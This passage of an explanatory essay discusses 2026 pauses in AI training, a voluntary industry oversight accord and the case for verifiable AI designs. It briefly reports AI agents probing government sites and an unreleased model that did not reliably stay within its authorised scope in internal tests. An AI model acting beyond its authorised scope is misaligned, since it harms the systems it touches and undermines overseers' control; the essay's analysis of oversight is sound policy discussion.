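A long enough pause would help any design that is behind, but the pauses so far have been short or limited to one company. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Even ARIA's cancelled project would have needed two years, and Dalrymple's hopeful case would take ten years.

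OpenAI is also using the time to make its existing networks safer rather than looking for a replacement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump that month covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These measures address the pace and oversight of AI development, but they don't require companies to use a more specifiable design or fund work on one.

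Dalrymple thinks a pause could do harm. He told Vals that pausing in 2023 would have been better, but that openly available reasoning models are now very close to dangerous abilities, so defenders quickly need well-behaved AI to rewrite critical software in verified form. Vals answers that many people would dispute this, since training runs are still so expensive. Dalrymple said this before the Hugging Face incident, which seems to weaken the argument for relying on well-behaved AI, but also showed how badly critical software needs better security.

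The incidents may help other designs more by making unreliability more expensive. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). An unreleased model earns nothing from the public, so a checker that could prove the model would stay within certain limits might be worth a lot, even if it slowed the model down. That gives companies a commercial reason to put explicit limits around their networks, but much less reason to replace them.
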